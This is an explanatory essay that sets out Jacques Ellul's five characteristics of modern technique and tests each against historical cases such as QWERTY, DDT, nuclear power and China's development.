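# Jacques Ellul's five characteristics of modern technique

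## What Ellul meant by technique, and what kind of claims he made about it

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist, historian of law and lay Protestant theologian who taught for most of his career in Bordeaux. His best-known book, *The Technological Society*, came out in French in 1954 and in a revised English edition in 1964. In it, he argues that modern methods of getting things done differ in kind from all earlier ones, and he gives five characteristics that distinguish them: automatism, self-augmentation, monism, universalism and autonomy. He ascribes all five to *technique*, a word he uses far more broadly than most people do.

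### Technique is more than machines

In a "Note to the Reader" at the front of the English edition, Ellul defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency". He specifies that the efficiency is absolute only for a given stage of development, so a method that engineers calculated to be the best available in 1850 was technique in 1850, even if they later found a better one. The methods may also belong to any field of human activity, not just engineering. His examples range from shaving to the organisation of the Normandy landings, and he allows that there are techniques of friendship and of swimming.

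Machines are therefore only part of technique, though Ellul thinks technique began with the machine, which remains its purest case and the model that other techniques approach. A manager in an insurance office who times the clerks, cuts the claim form from four pages to one and fixes the order in which papers pass between desks has introduced a technique without any new machine, because calculation has replaced habit as the reason for working that way. In *The Technological System*, the sequel to the earlier book, Ellul (1980) describes the ideal administration as one that runs like an engine, with each office a component and each person a part, and he holds that techniques of efficiency turned administration into bureaucracy. The sequel's translator writes "technology" for the same French word that the first book's translator rendered as "technique". For the same reason, Ellul thinks "industrial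 society" is too narrow a name for the modern world, since industry consists of machines and a certain organisation of production, and he counts both as technique.

Propaganda is another of his standard cases. A ministry that tests several slogans, measures which one moves opinion and repeats it on a schedule is using a technique applied to people. Ellul classes propaganda as a "human technique", along with medicine, teaching methods, vocational guidance and advertising. Apart from mechanical techniques, his other classes are economic techniques and techniques of organisation.

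He also denies that technique is applied science, a common view that he says fits only the physical sciences in the nineteenth century. His counterexample is the steam engine, which Denis Papin, Thomas Savery and others developed by trial and error long before physicists explained it. Similarly, the manager with the stopwatch in the insurance office did not need a science of offices first.

Later sociologists have tended to define technique more neatly. Robert K. Merton, who wrote a foreword to the English edition, defined it as any complex of standardised means for reaching a result fixed in advance, and described a civilisation devoted to "continually improved means to carelessly examined ends". Elwell (2026), in *The Sociology of Technique*, defines it as the rational methodology organisations use to reach their goals as efficiently as the technology and social organisation of the day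 permit. Elwell's definition is narrower than Ellul's wording, which also covers things people do for themselves, such as shaving, but it fits most of the cases Ellul discusses at length: factories, armies, planning offices and police forces.

Ellul also distinguishes technical operations from the *technical phenomenon*, his name for all modern techniques taken together as one social fact. Anyone who follows a method to reach an end performs a technical operation, whether splitting a flint or programming a computer, and people have always done this. The technical phenomenon appears only when people bring reason and conscious comparison to their operations. They then calculate which method works best, in every field, rather than settling for one that works. Ellul identifies the technical phenomenon with this preoccupation, which he ascribes to the great majority of his contemporaries. So although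 he often writes of technique as if it had a will, by his own definition it consists partly of what people want and look for.

### Fifty shells

Ellul opens Chapter II, where he sets out the five characteristics, by asking whether the present differs from the past only in scale, since people have always used techniques. He answers that comparing the techniques themselves cannot settle this. In his example, fifty shells of the same calibre explode. A physicist or a chemist would record fifty nearly identical events, with the same noise, flash and scatter of fragments. But if forty-nine shells explode in a remote place and the fiftieth explodes in the middle of a platoon of soldiers, the results differ because the relation between the explosion and its surroundings has changed.

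Ellul therefore looks for the new characteristics in the relation between technique and society. His thesis could hold even if a Roman aqueduct and a modern water main were alike in every respect that interests an engineer. For the same reason, a long list of unprecedented machines would not prove it. He has to show that technique used to occupy a different place in human life, and that historical claim is much harder to check than a claim about shells, which can be tested by counting the wounded.

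### Technique before the eighteenth century

According to Ellul, in every civilisation up to the eighteenth century technique applied to few areas of life, chiefly production, war and hunting, consumption (such as clothing and housing) and magic. Even in these areas, it was seldom what people cared about most. They treated work as a punishment, did only as much as survival required, and preferred consuming less to working more. When a New England family invited its neighbours to a "bee", a day of shared work, the job was little more than a pretext for company.

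People also usually had few tools for a given task and made little effort to improve them. The worker's skill made up for poor tools. A craftsman who wanted a better result practised longer with the same tool, whereas a modern manufacturer would redesign the tool so that anyone could use it.

Techniques were also local. Social groups were closed to outsiders and communicated little, and each technique was tied to the customs and beliefs of the people who used it, so a neighbouring people could not simply adopt it. Techniques spread slowly and changed slowly where they were already in use.

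Ellul concludes that these limits left room for choice, the feature that matters most to his argument. Because technique covered so little and did not spread easily, very different types of society could exist side by side. Within a society, a person could turn away from its techniques, take up a contemplative life and manage perfectly well. Ellul claims that the modern world no longer leaves room for such choices.

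Ellul's account of technique in earlier societies is plausible in outline, but his evidence is thin. In his foreword, Merton judged that Ellul handled historical material more sparingly and with less assurance than Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology. Ellul also credits Rome with a highly developed technique of law and administration, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that technique was limited to a few areas, namely production, war, consumption and magic, unless "few" means few by modern standards. In his own 1964 foreword, Ellul denies that people in the past were free. He writes that taboos, rites and prohibitions hemmed them in, and that modern people are not more determined than they were but differently determined. The choice he attributes to earlier people was freedom with respect to technique.

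### The characteristics of modern technique

When Ellul turns to the present, he first mentions two characteristics that he considers too well known to need arguing. One is rationality. In every field, technique applies calculation and system to what people used to do spontaneously, as in the division of labour, the setting of standards and the fixing of production norms. The other is artificiality. Technical means create a world of their own that destroys or subordinates the natural one and does not let it recover, as when a hydroelectric scheme diverts a waterfall into a pipe. Ellul expected this to go very far. He wrote that once engineers could make artificial auroras, the whole planet would live in perpetual day, but this has not happened in the seven decades since.

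He then names the five characteristics that he thinks need arguing. Automatism is the claim that the most efficient method selects itself, so people no longer choose among methods. Self-augmentation is the claim that technique grows out of earlier technique, almost without decisive human intervention. Monism is the claim that techniques form one indivisible whole, whose good and bad parts nobody can separate. Universalism is the claim that technique spreads to every country and every area of life. Autonomy, the broadest of them, is the claim that technique follows its own rules, whatever economics, politics, morals or individuals require.

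### How strongly Ellul meant it

Ellul states the five characteristics with few hedges. Most of the hedges are in the foreword he wrote for the 1964 edition, ten years after the French original, when he could see how readers might interpret him.

The foreword limits the claims in two ways. First, they concern collective trends. Ellul believes in a social reality that exists independently of individuals and is more than the sum of their actions, and he admits that this puts him on one side of a dispute among sociologists. He does not deny that individuals act or have some inner freedom, but he holds that their separate acts do not show up at the level he is studying. One accountant who prefers a paper ledger is no evidence against a claim about accounting as a whole. This is reasonable, but Ellul does not say how many such accountants would count as a trend.

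He also offers a probability and not a fate. Things will go as he describes, he writes, "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself", or if nothing else of decisive weight intervenes. He lists three things that could prove him wrong:

- A general war could destroy so much that no technological society would survive it.
- Growing numbers of people could recognise the threat to their personal and spiritual life and resolve to change the course of events.
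- God could intervene, and change either the direction of history or human nature.

Ellul does not estimate how likely any of these is, because he thinks sociology has no means of doing so. He compares himself to a doctor who diagnoses a disease and guesses its course, but knows that the patient may recover by a miracle, or that a patient with tuberculosis may die of a heart attack instead.

The exceptions for war and an act of God do little to weaken Ellul's thesis, since almost any social forecast would fail in those circumstances. The exception for an awakening is a much larger concession. If the technical phenomenon consists in part of a general preoccupation with efficiency, then people who lost that preoccupation would remove part of the phenomenon. Read with this exception, the book is a forecast of what happens while nobody seriously resists. That makes it less alarming than many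 of Ellul's sentences sound, but also harder to refute, because he could attribute any successful collective restraint to the beginning of the awakening. He does not say how large such a movement would have to be.

The body of the book also contains qualifications, which sometimes conflict with the surrounding text. In discussing self-augmentation, Ellul states two "laws" of technical growth. Some sixty pages later, at the start of the chapter on the economy, he says it is useless to speak of laws, and on the next page he admits to taking an extreme view. The two passages about laws are consistent only if the earlier "laws" are regularities that have held so far, a reading that also fits the foreword.

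At the end of chapter II, Ellul says that he has considered only the forces moving society and has left out the residues, meaning whatever survives from an earlier state of things. Historians often make such choices, and someone writing about the railways in 1850 could fairly leave out the stagecoach. But the choice can become a way to dismiss every inconvenient fact. A village that still farms by custom is plainly a residue, but a parliament that forbids a profitable technique could be either a residue or a moving force that Ellul overlooked, and labeling it doesn't settle which. The fairest test is probably how a practice changes over time. Residues shrink, so a practice that holds steady or grows for several decades should count as evidence against him.

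John Wilkinson, who translated the book, also thought literal-minded readers needed a warning, and put one in the introduction. But Ellul argues for the characteristics at length and with examples, so at least some of what he says should be taken literally. It is sensible to take each characteristic in its strongest wording and then find the nearest qualification, such as the bracket that ties "absolute efficiency" to a stage of development. A qualification usually shows what he was prepared to defend, and if there is none, he should be held to the strong wording.

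By 1977, when the sequel appeared in French, Ellul thought that the stage of the "technological society" had passed and that technique had become a system. He therefore divided the characteristics into two groups. The first group describes the technical phenomenon itself and includes autonomy, unity (his later word for monism), universality and a new characteristic, totalization. The second describes its progress and includes self-augmentation, automatism and others, such as its advance from cause to cause without a final goal.

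## Automatism and self-augmentation: how methods are chosen and how they multiply

Automatism and self-augmentation both concern how much people still decide, the first when they pick a method and the second when new methods appear.

### The one best way

Ellul borrows the phrase "the one best way" from the efficiency engineers of the early twentieth century. He argues that once people have measured competing methods and found the most efficient one, they have nothing left to decide. He compares this to arithmetic, where 4 is greater than 3 no matter who does the comparing. In his view, a person faced with two methods is only a device for recording their results, and a machine could do the same job. He also thinks there is nothing to debate when surgeons become able to perform a previously impossible operation.

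Ellul's comparison works if each method has a single score. But suppose a factory can clean its storage tanks in two ways. The first costs $100 a tank and injures three workers for every 10,000 tanks. The second costs $120 a tank and injures one. Neither method is better in the way that 4 is greater than 3, because the first is cheaper and the second is safer. Over 10,000 tanks, the second method costs an extra $200,000 and prevents two injuries, or $100,000 per injury prevented. Arithmetic can't determine whether preventing an injury is worth that much, so the methods can't be ranked until a manager, a union or a legislature decides. If the second method were cheaper as well as safer, nobody would have to make that judgment and Ellul would be right.

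Ellul knew that people sometimes drop a method that is excellent by one measure. For example, manufacturers who had concentrated production in enormous plants began to spread it out again, and some gave up record output for lower but steadier output. Ellul answers that they had simply analysed the results more thoroughly and found the old method less efficient from another point of view. But they had changed what they were measuring, and they did so by choosing to value steadiness over volume, not by calculation.

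Automatism is more plausible as a claim about which criteria people prefer. In the sequel, Ellul complains that French road builders felled huge numbers of trees to clear the approaches to highways. When trees compete with the speed of cars, he writes, speed wins, because "the option was taken in advance". Somebody did weigh trees against speed, but the result was predictable because nearly everyone with a say already valued speed more. One can test this version by looking for cases in which people refused an efficient method. Ellul first says that people never forgo a usable device, and then, a few lines later, that they very rarely do. He can defend only the second claim, since he gives an exception himself, the American supersonic airliner, which Congress stopped funding in 1971.

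### Shelved patents and keyboards

Some of Ellul's own evidence shows people blocking the more efficient method. He reports that capitalist firms buy patents on new machines and never use them, because the new machines would replace existing ones that have not yet paid for themselves. He mentions this while describing the communist complaint that capitalism holds technique back, and his interest is in the complaint, which assumes that leaving a better machine unused is an offence. This is good evidence that people believe efficient methods ought to prevail, but poor evidence that they do. A firm that shelves a patent has compared two machines and kept the less efficient one because it earns more. That is also hard to reconcile with Ellul's later denial that the drive for profit explains why capitalists use technique.

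A less efficient method can also win without anyone suppressing its rival. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economist Paul David argued that this happened with the standard QWERTY typewriter keyboard. Langlois and Savage, in *Standards, Modularity, and Innovation*, summarise his account as saying that the layout won largely by historical accident, and that once it was dominant, the skills of people who had learned to type on it locked everyone else in.

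Suppose a rival layout lets people type 5% faster but takes 100 hours to learn. Someone who types for 1,000 hours a year would save about 48 hours a year and recover the training time in a little over two years. But a typist who works on other people's machines is locked into the old layout, because the new one is no use to them until the owners replace the machines, and the owners have no reason to do so until typists have learned the new layout.

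Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that they could find virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout. The ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak ahead by 2.3% to 6.2%. If they are right, QWERTY is a weak example of a bad standard winning. It is still awkward for Ellul, because on his account even a slightly faster keyboard should have won. He could reply that the cost of retraining is part of efficiency. But then the best method depends on what people already use, and the "one best way" may differ between an office full of QWERTY machines and an empty one.

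In the sequel, Ellul comes close to accepting this. He redefines automatism as the application of techniques according to choices that earlier techniques induce and that people can divert only with great difficulty. The keyboard fits this definition whoever is right about typing speeds. So does his example of French television. In 1947 France adopted a picture of 819 lines, but to move to colour it later had to switch to the common standard of 625 lines, which gave a less sharp picture. Ellul calls this a fine example of automatism, but his new definition no longer implies that the most efficient method wins.

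Ellul was reluctant to abandon that implication. He grants that the builders of the first nuclear power stations had real choices, and that France and Britain chose natural uranium because they wanted plutonium for bombs. But he adds that testing eventually proved enriched uranium to be "the only usable formula". Canada, however, has generated electricity from natural uranium and heavy water since the 1960s.

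### Technique against everything else

Under automatism, Ellul also argues that a technique always wins against a non-technical method, so a rival must adopt the technique or lose.

Ellul's main example is Lenin. Ellul says politics used to be an art whose results depended on the politician's gifts. Lenin turned it into a method that even a mediocre politician could apply with decent results, and his opponents then needed a method of their own. Ellul's other example is propaganda. He argues that a country under attack from propaganda gains nothing by appealing to religion or educating the public, because only propaganda can answer propaganda. In the sequel, he supports this with a passage in which Hitler compares this approach to fighting poison gas with poison gas.

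This arms-race logic is convincing when two sides want the same thing and the loser cannot recover. Ellul is right that an engineer who insists on century-old methods will not find a job. Hitler, however, is an unreliable source on the power of propaganda, since he had good reason to make his own sound irresistible. Much of life also involves no competition, and people who cook for friends, for example, do not have to match a factory's cost per meal.

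Ellul noticed that some older activities were coming back. In his account, radio displaced the village guitarist and the small cinema orchestra, but once cheap records had filled daily life with music, people began to play for themselves again. Hand-woven cloth likewise returned after nylon. He dismisses these revivals as luxuries, which technique permits as a benevolent dictator permits his subjects a few whims. His claim is then that older ways can return as pastimes or luxuries, but not as serious competitors. This describes weaving fairly well, but it is much narrower than his statement that everything non-technical is being eliminated.

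### How literally Ellul meant automatism

Ellul hardly qualifies the comparison with 3 and 4 in the first book. In the sequel, he repeats it almost word for word, along with the surgical operation and the person who merely registers results, but he adds concessions. He grants that automatism has "a large measure of indetermination". People choose among several possibilities at the start, and automatism then eliminates the choices that fail technically. He writes that "everything takes place as if" technique moved by itself, and he denies that he is describing a mysterious force.

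Ellul adds a third kind of automatism, the adjustment of society to new techniques. His main concession here is that he is describing what the average Westerner wants to happen more than what does happen. As a counterexample, he reports that large firms that installed computers found their outdated structures now worked well enough, so they put off reforms they would otherwise have had to make.

Ellul therefore allowed that people may face a real choice between methods, but he held that their choice lasts only if it agrees with the technical results. This claim is reasonable where people agree on what to measure and can test the alternatives. In the tank-cleaning case, they can test the alternatives but do not agree on what to measure, so more testing would not help.

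### How techniques multiply

Self-augmentation concerns where new methods come from. In the first book, Ellul writes that technique grows almost without decisive human intervention. In the sequel, he drops the "almost" but adds that everything occurs "as if" this were so. He compares the process to a market, which nobody sets out to create but which forms from many separate offers and purchases and has regularities of its own. Similarly, people each want to improve one tool or procedure, and their improvements add up to a general advance that none of them planned.

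Ellul argues that most of the advance consists of thousands of small, anonymous improvements. When enough of them have accumulated, the next step becomes obvious and somebody takes it. This would explain why several countries claim the telephone, the radio, the cinema and the car. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, so it would soon have been invented without Bell.

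Ellul goes further and concludes that technicians are interchangeable. He writes that nobody needs to be intelligent or educated to advance technique, and that any average student or diligent professional will do. Simultaneous invention does not support this. Bell and Gray had both been working on ways to send several telegraph messages along one wire, and very few people in 1876 could have replaced either of them. Ellul also claimed, in a work published in 1977, that only large firms can provide the conditions for this kind of growth. Small firms such as Apple were starting the personal computer industry at the time.

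New techniques also make others possible. The internal combustion engine led to the car, the aeroplane and the submarine. Sometimes one technique creates a demand for another, as when engineers need a material that does not exist in nature and chemists have to invent it. Ellul denies that anyone steers this growth towards what people need, and contrasts the effort put into walking on the moon with that put into feeding people. Yet in the same chapter he discusses the Green Revolution, in which plant breeders set out to grow more food and succeeded.

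Finally, techniques multiply because they cause problems that, Ellul says, only more technique can solve. His example in the first book is a device that disposes of kitchen waste. The waste pollutes the rivers, so the city has to treat the water. In the sequel he adds scrapped cars. France built a plant at Athis-Mons that could crush 75,000 tons of them a year, but an administration was also needed to organise their collection.

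These are good examples, but Ellul generalises too quickly. He writes that once farmers use pesticides, they cannot go back, because the insects will have adapted and will be worse than ever. But in 1986 Indonesia banned 57 insecticides from its rice fields, after spraying had killed the predators that kept a major pest in check, and harvests kept rising. The government also taught farmers to monitor pests and protect the predators, and Ellul could reply that this is a technique too. It does fit his definition, but that definition is so broad that it covers almost any well-considered answer to a problem. This makes it nearly true by definition that only technique can solve technical problems.

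### The two laws

Ellul sums up this growth in two laws. The first is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation. People lose techniques on a large scale only when a whole society collapses.

Individual techniques do disappear. No airline has carried passengers faster than sound since Concorde stopped flying in 2003. But Ellul says his law applies to the whole body of techniques, and any one of them may stop "for a certain period". When governments cut space and nuclear research around 1970, he told worried scientists that growth would resume in some other field. The law has held for industrial societies so far. It is also hard to refute, because he does not say how long a stop may last.

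The second law is that technical progress tends to be geometric, multiplying by the same factor in each equal period. Ellul says that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half. Fifteen doublings is a 32,768-fold increase, so a country with 100 such people in 1800 would have had more than three million by 1950.

Historical counts suggest a slower rise. In 1972 Harriet Zuckerman and Merton, who had written the foreword to Ellul's book, gave the doubling time for scientists as about fifteen years (quoted in Science Surf's *Doubling time*). That makes ten doublings over 150 years, a 1,024-fold rise, which is one thirty-second of Ellul's figure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Ellul counts technicians as well. His rate is closer to that of scientific publications, which doubled every ten or eleven years according to *Quantitative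 Measures of the Development of Science* (1951), by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price.

Price also found that physics as a whole grew exponentially, while a specialised field, the theory of determinants and matrices, grew exponentially only up to a point, then by a steady amount each year. This fits Ellul's view that the law applies to the ensemble and not to each technique. But Price thought the ensemble would have to slow down too. In a 1963 passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*, he calculated that another hundredfold increase would mean two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, point out that research has still kept expanding.

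### Combinations and the cost of research

Ellul explains geometric growth by the way techniques combine: the more of them there are, the more new combinations people can make. But the number of possible pairs grows only quadratically. Doubling the number of techniques from ten to twenty roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 45 to 190. The growth is geometric only if we count combinations of every size. Ten techniques give 1,013 combinations of two or more, twenty give 1,048,555, and each further technique roughly doubles the total.

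However, nearly all of those combinations are useless, so the rate of progress depends on how many combinations people try and how many of them work. If a tenth of all pairs yielded a new technique each decade, ten techniques would produce 4.5 new ones and twenty would produce 19, so growth would be even faster than geometric. Growth would slow if the useful share fell quickly enough as the number of pairs increased. Ellul gives no reason to expect either outcome.

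The best evidence on this point came much later, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that research productivity was falling sharply across industries, products and firms. To keep doubling chip density at the pace of Moore's law, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips did improve geometrically, as the second law would suggest, but only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

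Ellul thought that people were becoming mere recorders of results. By October 2026, OpenAI's AI agents were completing an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Anthropic tested its model Claude against human researchers on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research, and Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), so they do considerably more than record results.

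### How literally Ellul meant self-augmentation

Ellul says only that progress "tends to" be geometric, and he does not predict that it will continue forever. In both books he says that a human being must always take part in technique's growth, though anyone with the right training can do so.

In the sequel, Ellul says that technique "could not generate itself, of course". In the previous chapter, though, he says it can generate itself, and he describes the way technical problems lead to technical solutions as "nothing but self-generation". The market comparison suggests that he meant the first, more modest statement. He also says that when he writes of technique "appealing" or "responding", he is referring to technicians, whose training and role determine what they ask and answer.

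His claim therefore depends on the word "decisive". He accepts that people make decisions about research, but thinks they decide only how to continue, never whether to. His example is a report on what the American space agency NASA should do after the Apollo moon landings. Ellul says the report reconsidered everything except the need to go on. But people who plan the future of their own programme seldom propose to end it, and by his own account politicians had already abruptly slowed the space programme in February 1970.

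## Monism and universalism: one indivisible whole that spreads everywhere

Monism concerns how closely techniques are connected, and universalism how far they spread. Ellul's French word for monism is *unicité*, as Heystee notes in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (2023). His translator, John Wilkinson, explained in a footnote that it means something like oneness or indivisibility. The word covers three claims, each needing its own evidence: that all techniques share the same features, that they depend on one another, and that nobody can keep their good effects without the bad ones.

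Ellul's first claim, that different techniques have features in common, is the easiest to accept. He compares running an office with building an aircraft, and in both cases people do divide up the work, set standards and measure the results. In the sequel, he adds PERT, a planning method that the US Navy developed for its Polaris missiles and managers then applied to complicated projects of every kind. But he defines technique as rational method aimed at efficiency, so whatever he counts as technique will have these features. Shared features also don't make things inseparable, since a city can close one bridge even though all bridges have a good deal in common.

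### From the flying shuttle to propaganda

Ellul's main illustration of the second claim begins in the textile trade, where each new machine created an imbalance in production that took another machine to correct. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let weavers work much faster. They soon used yarn faster than spinners could make it, and inventors responded with spinning machines, starting with James Hargreaves's jenny in the 1760s. These machines then produced more yarn than hand weavers could use, until Edmund Cartwright and others built power looms.

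Ellul traces how mechanised cotton mills made other techniques necessary. A factory full of machines cost more than most families could pay, so owners needed new methods of finance. They also needed better transport to bring in cotton and send out cloth. Workers crowded into towns near the mills, and somebody had to plan those towns and keep the inhabitants fed, orderly and entertained. Only the state was large enough to coordinate all this. A state that organises so much of people's lives needs their cooperation, which it gets through propaganda.

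The early links are much stronger than the later ones. It took several spinners to supply one weaver, so a faster loom was bound to cause a shortage of yarn, although about thirty years passed before Hargreaves addressed it. Governments, by contrast, had a choice about how to develop railways. Belgium planned its main lines as a state project in the 1830s, while Britain left the job to private companies. The last link is the weakest, since rulers and churches were organising propaganda well before there were factories. The word "propaganda" comes from a body that Pope Gregory XV set up in 1622 to spread the Catholic faith.

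The sequel has better evidence. Ellul reports that around 1970 more than half of all computers were unprofitable, because people ran them with programs designed for earlier generations of machines. Slow card readers and telephone lines also limited what computers could do. He also compares technique to an electricity network, in which one broken line can strand the 260,000 suburban workers who arrive at the Gare du Nord in Paris. Ellul is right that this kind of dependence makes the whole more fragile, but it doesn't make the whole indivisible. Engineers fit circuit breakers to a network so that they can cut off one part and keep the rest running.

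### Can a technique be misused?

The third claim matters most, because it rules out the common view that techniques are neutral and only their uses are good or bad. Ellul's argument against that view runs as follows:

1. A technique is a method, and a method has rules.
2. Only one way of using it follows those rules, namely the most efficient way.
3. Anyone who uses it in another way is not using it as a technique.
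4. So there is no such thing as a bad use of a technique. People either use it as its rules require or fail to use it.

In Ellul's example, a careless driver uses a car badly only in the sense that he gets less from it than it could give. A man who runs over his neighbour has committed a crime, which Ellul doesn't count as a use of the car.

The argument works for incompetence but not for the choice of ends, which is what people usually mean when they complain of misuse. One team of physicists can build a bomb and another a reactor, and both can follow the rules of their craft perfectly. A poisoner who calculates the dose correctly has made no technical mistake either. Ellul could answer that the bomb and the reactor are two techniques, each with a single correct use, but somebody would still have to choose between them, and that choice raises the same moral question. He would reply that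 technicians do not admit moral reasons for such a choice, but that is a separate claim, which falls under the characteristic of autonomy.

Ellul made the same case against Lewis Mumford, who admired the printing press as a marvel of precision and cooperation but despised the vulgar newspapers it printed. Ellul objected that the press and the newspaper belong together. He argued that people who live among machines need an outlet for their frustrations, and that editors use psychological techniques to provide one. If newspapers were high-minded, he thought, either nobody would buy them and the presses would stand idle, or readers deprived of their outlet would eventually revolt against technical society. Ellul offers no evidence for the revolt, and the same kind of press also printed *Le Monde*, a serious newspaper that he cites throughout the sequel. *Totalitarian Technics* (Brosnahan, 2025),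 which discusses AI scribes that record and summarise conversations between doctors and patients, contrasts Mumford's view that people could still redirect technology towards democratic ends with Ellul's view that they could not.

### Side effects and police files

Ellul has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on what "use" means. He says every technique has side effects nobody can foresee. People apply a new technique too quickly to study its consequences, because the problem is urgent or they want a return on the large sums they have spent. Good intentions don't help, since nobody can intend to avoid a harm nobody has thought of.

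DDT is his best example. During the Second World War, the Allied armies used this insecticide against the lice that carry typhus, and people believed it was harmless to warm-blooded animals. Later, researchers found it in cow's milk and human fat, and birds of prey that had absorbed it laid eggs too thin-shelled to survive. Nobody had planned this damage, and a user with better intentions would have caused it too.

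But Ellul also says that the side effects are "much more disastrous than the lack of the technique would have been". As a general rule, this is false. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination ended it in the late 1970s, while the vaccine killed about one or two per million first-time recipients. Even with DDT, governments eventually separated much of the good from much of the bad. Under the Stockholm Convention of 2001, they agreed to stop using it on crops but let countries keep using it against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Reaching that agreement took them more than half a century, so Ellul was right that people find out about side effects late.

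His other case is the police. Everyone welcomes better files and laboratories for detectives, expecting the police to use them on criminals. But to be sure of catching every criminal, the police must know about everyone, including people's friends and amusements. Ellul concludes that police techniques have as their necessary end "the transformation of the entire nation into a concentration camp". He adds that he does not mean terror or arbitrary arrests. In his view, the best surveillance is the kind people hardly notice.

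The history of DNA records in Britain shows that Ellul was right that the police would want a complete file, but wrong that they would necessarily get one. British police took samples from people they arrested and kept the profiles even of those who were never convicted. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the practice in 2008, and Parliament changed the law in 2012. The authorities then deleted more than 1.7 million profiles, even though a complete file would have solved more crimes.

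### The reactor and the bomb

Ellul thought atomic energy showed especially clearly that people cannot have the good uses of a technique without the bad. He argued that scientists could not have gone straight to peaceful power, as many of his contemporaries wished they had, because the bomb was the simplest application. Generating electricity required solving all the problems of the bomb and then several more.

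The dates do not fit. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. That bomb contained plutonium, which its makers could produce in quantity only in reactors, so the reactor had to come first for this design. Canada and Japan were generating nuclear electricity by 1963, and neither has built a bomb.

Ellul could reply that all of them relied on knowledge gained from weapons work. Fermi's reactor was part of the American bomb project, in which Canada was a partner. Japan's first commercial nuclear power station was based on a British design for making plutonium as well as electricity. The historical point is fair, since governments paid for the research so quickly because they were at war and wanted a weapon. But this makes the bomb the reason for the spending, not a technical stage that every engineer must pass through.

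Ellul adds that whoever has such a weapon will be led to use it, because people necessarily use every technique as soon as it is available. He quotes Jacques Soustelle, the French minister responsible for atomic energy until shortly before France's first test in February 1960. Soustelle said of the bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Ellul calls this a master phrase for all technical evolution.

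Soustelle's remark does not match what many states have done. Sweden worked on a bomb for years and gave up. Germany and Japan have long had the skills to build one but have not, and South Africa built six and dismantled them. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The remark reveals more about how officials justify themselves. His government had made a decision that other governments in a similar position declined to make, and he described it as unavoidable.

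### How far Ellul stood by monism

In the sequel, Ellul repeats that nobody can distinguish good techniques from bad ones, and refers readers to the first book for the details. He adds an argument about reform. Specialists find the best answer to their own problem but cannot see why nobody applies it, because the obstacle lies in another field. Economists, for instance, had worked out that France should cut its farming population to 15% of the total. But people who left the land would need homes and jobs in cities that were already struggling to provide them. Ellul concludes that reformers face "a profoundly unsettling all or nothing", because they cannot challenge one technique without challenging the whole system.

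His own example doesn't support anything so drastic. Farming now employs fewer than 3% of French workers. The move to the cities was painful for many farm workers, but France made it without first changing the whole system.

Just before the chapter on unity, Ellul writes that he does not consider technique's direction "absolutely irremediable", although changing it would take a tremendous effort. Since technique does not exist apart from the people who practise it, as Heystee also stresses, indivisibility must mean that when they try to separate techniques or their effects, they find it harder, slower and more expensive than they expected. That is a useful warning to reformers, but it is a weaker claim than the one Ellul clearly thought he had established.

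### How technique spreads between countries

Universalism is both geographic and qualitative. Geographically, Ellul says war and trade have done most to spread technique. Armies copy the weapons and organisation of enemies who beat them, and merchants look for customers abroad. Shared standards then lead countries to adopt more of the same techniques. A company can't run large oil tankers unless the ports at both ends have suitable berths and pumps. Governments and firms also send experts abroad to teach the methods that go with the machines.

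According to Ellul, the methods matter more than the machines. He mentions machines donated to African countries that then sat unused in sheds. He thinks the main obstacle was that using them required different working habits, a different organisation of the economy and even different family relationships, rather than a lack of skill. Japan after 1868 is his model of a country that adopted the machines and the social changes together.

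He is especially critical of the idea of a separate African or Chinese path. At a conference at the University of Ghana, reported in 1972, delegates rejected "intermediate" technology, meaning simple equipment suited mainly to villages, and called for native technology instead. Ellul says they meant Western technology in African hands. He also argues that poor countries must adopt technique to survive, but denies that this makes it morally desirable.

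Some of these passages use the colonial language of their time. Ellul writes of peoples as more or less "civilised", describes China as backward and sneers at Nigerian technicians for being proud of a rocket. The tone also affects the argument, because he treats African and Asian leaders who wanted technology as if they did not understand what they were asking for, though many of them had seen life without it first-hand. Ellul himself reports what sounds like a sensible choice by villagers in the Ivory Coast, who replaced straw with corrugated iron because it was stronger and needed no upkeep.

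### China and Buddhism

In the first book, Ellul assumes that all countries follow the same path of development. He writes that the United States represents the type that France will have reached in thirty years and China in possibly eighty, which for China means 2034, counting from 1954. If he meant the America of his own day, China reached that stage early. About 67% of its people lived in towns and cities in 2024, compared with 64% of Americans in 1950, and Chinese people now live longer than Americans did then. If he meant America as it would be in 2034, China is still much poorer per person, although it has far more high-speed railways and factory robots.

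China remains a one-party state, but Ellul allows for this. He says a technological country may be more or less dictatorial, provided officials and experts run it. In the sequel, he argues that the village blast furnaces, which Western admirers took for a new Chinese path, were an early stage of the usual one. He also says Deng Xiaoping's return guaranteed that modernisation would win. Deng's reforms began in 1978, a year after the French edition appeared, which makes this one of Ellul's best forecasts. He was less accurate about India, the one country he thought was not convinced of the value of technique. By then India had tested a nuclear device and put a satellite into orbit.

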